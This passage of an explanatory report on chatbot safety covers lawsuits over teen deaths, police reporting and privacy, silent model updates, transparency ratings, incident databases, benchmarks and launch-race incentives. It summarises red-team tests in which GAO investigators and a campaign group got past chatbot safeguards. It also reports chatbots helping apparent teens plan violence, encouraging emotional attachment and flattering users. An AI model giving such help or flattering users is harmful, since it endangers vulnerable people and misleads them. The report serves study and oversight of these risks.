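A later lawsuit concerns a death that occurred after those controls were available. According to his parents, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, asked ChatGPT on 30 March 2026 about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. His father said the family had never worried about Mathias's use of ChatGPT, which for nearly three years had been mostly for things like homework and photography.

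In early 2026, a California court grouped the Raine case with eleven others, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, including the Habibs', according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is again whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families' main claims have not yet gone to trial.

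### Privacy and the case for more monitoring

After deaths and shootings, critics asked why OpenAI had not done more with what it knew. But many people were furious when the company disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report users to the police, Noor Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism. Some feared "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home, according to the business site Storyboard18.

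The fear is reasonable given the numbers. In the example with two filters, reviewers have to judge 12,000 wrong flags. Even if they got 99 percent of these right, they would report 120 innocent people to the police every week. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, also warns in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that biased training data could lead filters to flag minorities too often.

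Monitoring can also discourage people from asking for help. Someone with suicidal or violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, and may stop if they expect a visit from the police. With over a million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning, a company could do more harm by discouraging a small share of them from talking than it prevents by reporting a few. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say how large it is.

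Supporters of reporting compare chatbot companies with therapists, who can have a legal duty to warn people about a patient's credible threat. Sharma replies that therapists have training and a licence to lose, while the companies have neither. A therapist also knows the patient. Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a company can identify a credible threat only from behaviour over many sessions. Using many sessions would mean accusing fewer innocent people, but it makes the privacy problem worse because the company has to store and connect more of what each person writes.

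The objection is much weaker when no person reads the conversation. If a filter wrongly flags a novelist as dangerous and ChatGPT leaves out some details about a weapon, the novelist loses a little time. The same mistake can be traumatic if the police act on it. A company can therefore use very sensitive filters to make the chatbot more careful or suggest a crisis line, but require strong evidence before banning a user and even stronger evidence before telling the police. OpenAI's system broadly works this way. Tumbler Ridge suggests that its standard for telling the police was too high, and OpenAI now seems to agree.

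Better detection of banned users would also intrude less on privacy than reading more conversations, because it affects a small number of people whom the company has already found to have broken its rules. Innocent users who share a computer or an internet address with a banned user could still be misidentified, so they need a way to appeal.

Other proposals would take some of the judgement away from the companies. One is an independent body to assess threats and set rules for sharing data without unnecessarily exposing users' identities. Another is to tell users plainly what the company monitors and when it may contact the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), written after the shooting, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued for greater openness instead of a duty to report.

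OpenAI's new safety reports could provide some of that openness, but a count of referrals to the police won't show whether the company is reporting too many people or too few. If 150 of 200 referrals in a quarter concern real threats, it may be reporting too few, but if only two do, it is probably reporting too many. To make this clear, OpenAI would have to follow up with the police and publish how many of its warnings were right.

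## Can outsiders verify what the companies say?

Even if OpenAI published how many of its warnings to the police were right, outsiders would have to trust its count. The same is true of most of what developers report about safety, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of a million chats and measure how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

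Outsiders can test a chatbot with their own questions, as Cisco did in its attacks on 15 models, but the developer may change the chatbot afterwards without telling anyone.

### What can change after a test

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort these changes into three layers:

- **The model.** A developer can train it further, replace it with a smaller model that imitates it, or store its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run.
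- **The system around the model.** This includes the standing instructions that the developer gives the chatbot, the filters, the search tools, and the software that decides which model answers a question. The developer can also change how much computing the model may use for each answer.
- **The surface, or the place where people use the model.** A model may behave differently in a chat app than through an API, the connection that lets other companies' software use it. A chatbot can also switch models in the middle of a conversation.

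An undisclosed change to a filter counts as a silent update even if the model stays the same. Such a change may well make the chatbot safer, and a developer that has just closed a jailbreak has good reason not to describe it in detail. But an outside tester who is unaware of the change won't know to test again.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for one of its API models through ten releases in nineteen months. It listed the releases in its release notes, but if a researcher reports only that she tested "deepseek-chat", readers can't tell which release she used.

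Researchers can detect some changes by sending the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers, but they usually can't tell which layer changed. If they test through the API, they may miss a change that affects only the chat app.

### Linking a chatbot to its safety tests

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about what they disclose, such as whether customers can keep using one exact version of a model and whether the list of changes mentions safety. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but it has no comparable chatbot and two questions did not apply to it, so its percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

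The table shows some of the results. The last row covers only the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API.

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Gives its API models dated or numbered names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a way to keep using one exact version | 5 of 9 |
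| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders link the model in use to its published safety tests | 0 of 9 |
| Says which exact version runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these developers publish safety test results, but outsiders can't confirm that the results apply to the product people are using. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can choose a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't list the dated version that produced each result.

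Anthropic came closest. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released version, which has a fixed name. However, some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it doesn't describe the model that customers get.

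Even if the tested and released models had the same name, that wouldn't prove they were the same version, because the developer supplies the name and outsiders can't see which model it refers to. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said in their survey answers that they had released the version they tested. They may well be telling the truth, but outsiders can't check that either.

Better links are technically possible. Replicate, a service that runs other developers' models, labels each one with a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. A tester can record the hash and check later whether it has changed. The tester still has to trust Replicate to report the hash honestly, but Replicate would have to lie to hide a change, while developers can currently hide one by saying nothing about it.

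Hosting services like Replicate also complicate testing, because they can make the same model behave differently. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. The results of a safety test run through one may therefore not hold for the other. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosting services on four questions. Six got three points, and Fireworks AI got two.

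#### How reliable is the scorecard?

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently. A gap of one or two points between developers therefore means little. The zeros in the table are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them. The paper is inconsistent about a smaller result, saying in one place that four developers document changes in the behaviour of existing models and in another that three do.

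Meta ranks last overall, but its score may be too low. Its API had a waiting list for part of the study, and questions the scorer couldn't check evidently earned no points. Most of the 29 questions concern practical matters for software developers, such as how much notice they get before a model becomes unavailable. Only seven are about safety tests, which matter most here. On those seven, Anthropic gets 5 points, Meta and OpenAI get 4 each, and Mistral and DeepSeek get none.

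### Obstacles to outside testing

Six of the nine developers have terms of use that may discourage independent tests. Cohere's terms explicitly restrict benchmarking (measuring a model's performance on a standard set of tasks). The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their models to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think a company could plausibly apply such a clause to testing. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and news reports said benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

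That case involved a direct competitor, so it's weak evidence that Anthropic would act against a university. Outside researchers regularly publish tests of these companies' models. Still, a cautious university lawyer might advise against a project that breaks the terms, and nobody would hear about the tests researchers decided not to run. Some researchers have asked for legal protection for this reason.

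Outside testers also need access to the models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that an API was the most common way to release the models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025, and that few models came with their training code. An outsider can question a model through an API but can't examine its inner workings. Large tests can also be expensive, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only five of 13 companies disclosed how outside researchers could use their models for free.

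Downloadable models are easier to check because researchers can keep a copy that never changes and test it for as long as they like. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had released their main models in this form when Wan and colleagues assessed them. But the test results may not apply to the developer's own chatbot, which may use different instructions and filters, or a newer version of the model.

### Have companies become less open?

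The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether companies disclose 100 pieces of information, from the water used in training to how they enforce their rules for users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026. That month, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported the fall and advised caution because the criteria had changed.

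The 2025 index also lacked five of the companies from 2024, and four new ones took part: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The newcomers averaged only 21.5 points. The fall of about 17 points (the exact average for 2025 was 40.7) can be split into three parts using the published scores.

| Reason for the change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five companies left, most likely with above-average scores | About −3 |
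| The nine companies in both editions scored lower | −5 to −6 |
| Four companies joined with low scores | −8.5 |

About two-thirds of the fall is therefore due to the change of companies. The rest could be because companies disclosed less or because the questions got harder. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the index, said that later editions would adjust the questions as AI changed. In 2025, 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged. Some had become stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

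Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because a company can include previously unpublished facts. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score then fell by 37 points, more than any other company's, although it had also stopped offering its main model for download.

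Some companies disclosed less about newer models. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of harmful answers it tried to prevent, but published no such report for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how software and human reviewers caught people who broke the rules, while the card for o3 included very little about this. OpenAI has since described the process in more detail in its account of how it handles threats of violence.

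The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Together, these changes suggest that companies have become somewhat less open, but by much less than the drop from 58 to 40 implies.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Just three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders enough detail to repeat those tests. OpenAI met the standard on five of the seven questions about monitoring after release, Anthropic on four, Google on three, Meta on two and xAI on none.

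### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge what companies do as well as what they disclose, because a published safety measure isn't necessarily a good one. For its Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

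Each reviewer graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. One might base a grade for current harms mainly on safety benchmarks, and another on lawsuits over users' deaths. This lets experts concentrate on what they think matters most, but makes the grades hard to reproduce. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

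All six areas count equally towards the overall grade. One of them, existential safety, covers preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored higher than a D+ in it. A company's overall grade therefore depends partly on how well it prepares for problems that today's chatbots don't have.

The institute's own goals also influence what it grades. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree it is safe. Reviewers also consider companies' positions on AI safety laws. A company could reasonably oppose the ban and still run a safe chatbot.

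These three indicators probably don't affect the top of the ranking. They belong to an area with ten indicators, so if a reviewer weighted all ten equally, these three would make up a twentieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.2 points on the institute's scale of 0 to 4.3. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. Small differences can matter lower in the ranking, where Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not.

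The choice of reviewers could matter more. Two of the seven are also known for activism. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a widely known public statement on AI risk. A panel with more people who doubt the dangers of AI might have given higher grades. The institute publishes the evidence its reviewers used, so readers who distrust the grades can judge for themselves.

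The index is better than the transparency index for following changes over time, because 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition. Since winter 2025, four companies' grades have fallen, Meta's has risen, and three have stayed the same. The two new indicators, which cover serious incidents and military use, may explain part of the decline. The evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in in July, which might have lowered OpenAI's grade if it had been included.

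### Comparing the three ratings

Seven developers appear in all three ratings. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's grade for current harms, the closest of its six areas to the safety of today's chatbots.

| Developer | Silent-updates score, out of 37 | Transparency index 2025, out of 100 | Institute's overall grade | Institute's grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 46 | C+ | B− |
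| OpenAI | 23 | 35 | C | C |
| Google | 18 | 41 | C | C |
| Meta | 8 | 31 | D+ | D− |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 32 | F | D− |
| xAI | 15 | 14 | F | F |
| Mistral | 15 | 18 | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in all three ratings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings rely heavily on the same documents, which the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that exaggerated its safety work in a system card could gain points in more than one rating.

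Abraham and Bucknall measure whether outsiders can follow changes to a model and connect it to its safety tests. The transparency index measures how much companies publish. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, for openness about a model it sells mainly to businesses. Neither the paper nor the index measures how often chatbots harm people. Both scores depend on what a company publishes, so a company could raise them without changing its chatbot, and fixing a dangerous fault without disclosing it would not raise them.

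The institute's grade for current harms comes closer, because it includes safety benchmarks and companies' responses to serious incidents. But benchmarks test models on prepared questions, and news reports cover only some of the harm. The institute says its evidence probably understates the harm, and lists self-harm, psychosis and wrongful deaths among the problems that are hard to count or compare between companies.

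## Are chatbots in use becoming safer or more harmful?

Most newer chatbots do better on standard safety tests than those from 2023, but skilled testers can still get around their safeguards. It is uncertain whether the average user is now less likely to come to harm. Incident databases record many more cases than they used to, but this could be because people use AI more or report more of the harm.

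### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. Their review makes the records fairly reliable, but the work is slow and depends heavily on English-language news.

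The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then labels an event an incident if AI has led to harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could. The monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total up to then, compared with a six-month average of 326.

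The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sometimes uses the labels "incident" and "hazard" broadly. Among the events dated 1 December 2026, it lists a plan to put a data centre into orbit as a hazard and a new lawsuit over Google's Gemini in schools as an incident, although the harm in the lawsuit is so far only alleged. Two other entries from that day apparently describe the same breach of Canadian government networks.

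Both sources have continued to grow. The table shows how many records the AI Incident Database added in each period. The figures up to July 2026 come from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), a quarterly post on the database's blog, and from its November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 editions. The last figure is based on the highest record number on the database's home page in mid-November.

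| Period in which editors added the records | New records | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | about 210 | about 60 |

The OECD's list grew by roughly 730 entries a month, from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to 19,533 at the start of December. That rate includes hazards as well as incidents, so it isn't comparable with January's 435 incidents.

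#### What the editors were looking for

The editors often add cases long after they happened. Atherton grouped 11 of the 148 records from May to July as cases involving chatbots and harm such as suicide, delusion or violence. At least eight of those 11 took place in 2025 or earlier. The 55 percent rise is also provisional, because the editors had a year longer to find cases from 2024 than from 2025.

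The count also depends on where the editors look. After reading about fake videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for older cases. At least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, more than are in the chatbot group. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs.

Most of the records have little to do with chatbot conversations. The chatbot groups account for 20 of the 257 records added from February to July 2026, or 8 percent. The share for all chatbot cases is higher, because some are in other groups, such as the one for false citations in court papers. The database also covers robotaxis and facial recognition. Scams involving fake videos, cloned voices and similar fakes account for 49 records, so a rise in the total could easily come from scams alone.

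### The denominator problem

To find out whether a product is getting more dangerous, we need to compare the harm with the amount of use. Road safety experts divide deaths by distance driven, because twice the traffic will probably mean more accidents even if drivers are just as careful. For chatbots, the number of users is a crude substitute for distance.

Recorded incidents rose 55 percent from 2024 to 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users rose 60 percent between March and October 2025 alone. These figures don't establish that harm per user fell, because the share of harm recorded in the database may have changed between years.

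The relationship is

recorded cases = users × harmful events per user × share of events recorded

The table shows what a 55 percent rise in recorded cases would mean for harm per user if we assume, for simplicity, that every record concerned a chatbot and that the number of users tripled.

| Share of harmful events recorded | Harm per user |
|---|---|
| Doubles | Falls by 74 percent |
| Stays the same | Falls by 48 percent |
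| Halves | Rises by 4 percent |
| Falls to a quarter | Roughly doubles |

The share of cases that are recorded could rise because more journalists cover AI and more families examine a relative's chats after a death. It could fall because newspapers lose interest in repeated cases of the same kind, or because chatbot use grows faster than a small group of editors can record cases. The rise in recorded cases therefore does not show whether chatbots have become safer or more dangerous per user.

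A change in how people use chatbots would complicate this further. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week and someone who discusses their marriage for three hours a day both count as one weekly user, but the second has far more opportunities to be harmed.

The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news. It says this share has fallen, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the OECD's data, found it stable. Either finding is a reason to be less alarmed by the rising totals. But the share would also fall in a month with many articles about AI companies' stock prices, even if chatbots were no safer.

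#### What counts as one incident?

A single record in the AI Incident Database can cover one victim or thousands. In the spring of 2026, the database added two records about scammers in Florida who sent AI images of lost dogs to the dogs' owners. Another record covers Discord's automatic moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake, so the two scams add twice as much to the total number of records as all of those bans.

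The problem of how to count incidents is particularly serious for chatbots because the same model talks to so many people. The flattering GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users all at once, and it could reasonably count as one incident or as many thousands. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists this as an unsettled question.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker helps a little by using language models to sort the database's records by type and severity (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Severity ratings keep a fake celebrity photo from counting as much as a death, but the cases that the database missed are still left out.

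#### Harm that nobody reports

Many harms from chatbots are private. Someone who follows bad advice about a drug may never connect the advice with feeling ill, and someone who drifts away from friends has no obvious event to report. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect such scattered effects, so the only evidence would come from the people affected.

Automatic monitoring misses even some ordinary technical failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than software, reported 38 percent of the incidents. A service failure should be much easier for software to detect than a user taking bad advice without complaint.

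Hospitals have systems for reporting mistakes, but these may not record that AI was involved. VA OIG, the watchdog for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that the department had no specific way to report safety problems with AI-written documentation. If a hospital added a way to report them, its recorded incidents would jump even if the software were improving.

### Putting the same questions to successive models

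Tests avoid the denominator problem because researchers know how many questions they asked. Researchers can also put the same questions to an old model and a new one to see whether the answers have improved.

Developers publish few test results that can be used to compare the safety of chatbots. Stanford HAI checked nine responsible-AI tests and found that, among seven leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one whose developer published results on more than two of them. Comparisons therefore depend largely on outsiders who run the tests themselves.

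One of the best sources is HELM Safety, a set of five tests run at Stanford. The tests cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and whether a model refuses harmless requests. The table gives some well-known models' scores from Stanford HAI's chart, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 0.85 | GPT-4o: 0.95 | GPT-5: 0.98 |
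| Anthropic | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.98 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 0.97 |
| Google | – | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.92 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.93 |
| Meta | – | Llama 3.1 405B: 0.90 | Llama 4 Maverick: 0.91 |
| xAI | – | – | Grok 4: 0.84 |

OpenAI's models improved considerably, mostly between 2023 and 2024. Other developers' scores changed by only about a point between 2024 and 2025. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's two-year-old GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a newer chatbot isn't necessarily safer. If people moved from ChatGPT to Grok, the average answer people get could become less safe even while each company improved its own product.

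The best models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can hardly distinguish them. Some of the questions have also been public for years, so developers could have trained their models to handle them. A score of 0.98 is an average of different tests, with questions chosen to provoke bad answers, so it doesn't mean that 2 percent of a chatbot's answers are dangerous.

#### False beliefs and false facts

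A chatbot that talks to someone with delusions has to recognise what the person believes without treating it as true. Researchers tested part of this skill in 24 models using the 13,000 questions in the KaBLE test. Stanford HAI reports separate results for models released before GPT-4o and for later ones.

| Whose false belief the question describes | Older models correct | Newer models correct |
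|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 79% | 95% |
| The user's own | 52.5% | 62.6% |

Errors about other people's false beliefs fell by about three-quarters, but errors about the user's own beliefs fell by only a fifth. These figures are averages, and results varied widely. DeepSeek R1, for example, correctly answered over 90 percent of the questions about true beliefs, but only 14.4 percent of the questions about the user's own false beliefs.

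A model can make these errors by correcting a false claim instead of acknowledging that the user believes it. That would be clumsy with someone in distress, but it isn't the same as agreeing with them, so the errors don't show that a chatbot would encourage a delusion.

OpenAI's own comparisons of how its models handle mental health have had mixed results. Its October 2025 update handled sensitive conversations better than GPT-4o did, but GPT-5.4 later did worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced.

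People who ask for medical advice also need a chatbot to get facts right. One ranking measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. The top models had error rates of 1.3 to 2.9 percent in one year and 1.8 to 5.4 percent the next. This increase doesn't show that models became less accurate, because, as Stanford HAI points out, the second ranking contained different models. Summarising a news article is also much easier than advising someone who has left out some of their symptoms.

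A newer test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including health. It penalises wrong answers but not refusals, so a model scores better by declining to answer than by guessing. The reported hallucination rates of 26 models ranged from 22 to 94 percent. Researchers could repeat such a test to track models' medical knowledge over time, but a single round shows only how much today's models differ.

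INTIMA, a test of how chatbots behave as companions, also has results from only one point in time so far. It uses 368 messages of the kind a lonely or attached user might send. All four models tested encouraged the attachment, for example by acting human, more often than they set limits or suggested talking to other people. Repeating the test on later models would show whether developers have changed this behavior.

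### What happens under attack

The tests above mostly measure how a chatbot responds to people who aren't trying to defeat its safeguards. AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons, compares a chatbot's responses in ordinary use with its responses under deliberate attack. It covers 12 kinds of danger and grades models on five levels from "poor" to "excellent".

Most models scored "good" or "very good" in ordinary use, but nearly all scored lower when testers tried to get around their safeguards, some by a full level or more. Because the attack test was a trial version, the published results identify models only by number. Readers therefore can't tell which companies' models are the weakest or whether new models resist attacks better than old ones.

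Some chatbots have given unsafe answers even to users who seemed to be children. In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-olds in 18 scenarios about violence. About 75 percent of the answers gave practical help and about 12 percent discouraged violence, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that one chatbot encouraged violence in seven cases.

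These results are far worse than one would expect from the HELM scores. A campaign group has reason to choose scenarios in which chatbots are likely to fail, so its 75 percent figure doesn't represent teenagers' everyday use. But the differences between chatbots are harder to dismiss. Claude consistently recognised the growing danger and tried to steer the supposed teenagers away from it, so the other developers can't blame the limits of the technology at the time.

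#### The Government Accountability Office's test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. GAO had already concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no generative AI system was immune to misuse.

The investigators tested whether four chatbots could help someone plan an attack. They used two imaginary scenarios, one aimed at mass casualties and one at economic damage, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

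With the help of outside experts, GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", although they contained errors. It did not test whether an attack would succeed. It also withheld its methods and did not identify which chatbot gave which answers.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Anthropic also said there were too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or compare the chatbots, and GAO agreed.

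OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The concern is reasonable, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. A novice might have got much less out of the same chatbot.

Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The test shows that the safeguards failed, but measuring how much more dangerous that failure made anyone would require a similar group to attempt the same task with only a search engine.

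Google and OpenAI pointed out that GAO had tested older models. OpenAI then reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. This is some evidence of improvement, but OpenAI ran the check itself. Replaying old requests is also a weaker test than a new attack, because an investigator who was refused would have tried something else.

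The companies' monitoring did not stop the tests either. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether that was a safety measure or a technical error.

We can't tell from four failures out of four how often ordinary users obtain dangerous help, because trained investigators spent hours trying to make the safeguards fail, and few users do that. But a company with hundreds of millions of users also has to plan for the few who will.

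### What lawsuits can show

Lawsuits such as those over Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge shooting provide a record of how a person and a chatbot talked over months, which incident counts and most tests lack. These records can show how harm might happen, for example when a chatbot repeatedly recommends a crisis line but continues the conversation.

Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often chatbots contribute to harm. A case reaches court only if someone finds the chats, suspects they mattered, wants to sue, and has the money or legal help to do so. The number of lawsuits can also be misleading, since dozens concern a single event, the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

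A lawsuit also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average. About 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have used it shortly beforehand. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, there would be about 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year. In either case, some bereaved families would find disturbing conversations and sue, but the deaths that ChatGPT helped to prevent would not lead to lawsuits.

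To find the overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used chatbots differently, ideally in a trial. The lawsuits are more useful for deciding what to test. With the family's permission, a developer could remove the personal details from the conversations in a case, turn them into a test, and run it on every new model before release.

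## When do companies hold a release back for safety, and when do they not?

A developer that finds a serious fault shortly before a launch can delay it, release a restricted version, or launch anyway and try to fix the fault later. People who expect companies to launch anyway usually argue that a company that delays may lose customers to a rival.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new chatbot almost ready. Each can launch now or spend two more months on tests. The chatbots will earn $200 million in total, split equally if the companies launch at the same time. If only one launches early, it wins customers from the other and earns $160 million, while the other earns $40 million.

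Early launches also cause more accidents. Each one costs both companies $25 million, because a scandal over one chatbot puts people off the other as well. The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars. All the figures are imaginary.

| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 100, B 100 | A 15, B 135 |
| A launches early | A 135, B 15 | A 50, B 50 |

If B waits, A earns $135 million by launching early and $100 million by waiting. If B launches early, A earns $50 million by launching early too and $15 million by waiting. A therefore earns $35 million more by launching early whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both launch early and earn $50 million each, although they would have earned twice as much if both had waited.

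The $35 million is the $60 million that an early launch takes from the rival, minus the company's $25 million share of the damage. The rival's share doesn't affect the company's decision, and neither does the harm to users, which isn't in the table.

The argument works only if a head start is worth more than the company's own share of the damage. Sam Schillace of Microsoft, who warned against delay in 2023, assumed that a few weeks' lead could decide who wins in the long run. But if customers switch easily between chatbots, a two-month lead might bring in $20 million instead of $60 million, and launching early would lose money. The argument also requires the extra tests to find a problem, and more of the same tests would not have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

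The companies in the example choose only once, while real developers launch several models a year and can respond to each other. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does, but launches early every time once the other has broken the arrangement. Breaking it brings in an extra $35 million once and costs $50 million in every later round. If *p* is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, waiting pays at least as well when

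100 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 135 + 50*p* / (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is at least 35/85, or about 41 percent. Two companies that expect to compete for years could therefore both wait without a law requiring it. But a company that thinks the next model will decide the race expects no later rounds, so it has little reason to hold back. Each company also has to know whether the other waited, but it can see a rival's launch date and not how much testing came before it. With many developers instead of two, a single impatient one can disrupt the arrangement.

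### What would make waiting pay

Liability could change the outcome. Suppose courts made a company pay $40 million for every early launch. If B waited, A would earn $95 million by launching early and $100 million by waiting. If B launched early, A would earn $10 million by launching early and $15 million by waiting. A would do better to wait in both cases, as it would with any payment above $35 million. If each early launch did $100 million of harm to users, the courts would have to charge the company for just over a third of it. The argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service therefore matters beyond the families' own cases, because the answer affects how much of the harm companies pay for.

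A regulator could get the same result with fines, or by forbidding a launch until the tests are complete. In the example, both companies would earn more under such a rule, as long as it applied to both. OpenAI's leaders made a similar point in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026. They wrote that the company's training pause that September came "at a real competitive cost", and called for shared standards so that caution is no longer a disadvantage.

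Companies might also wait to protect their reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to compete on safety in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) contrasted this with a race to the bottom that commercial incentives encourage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described one way this competition works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

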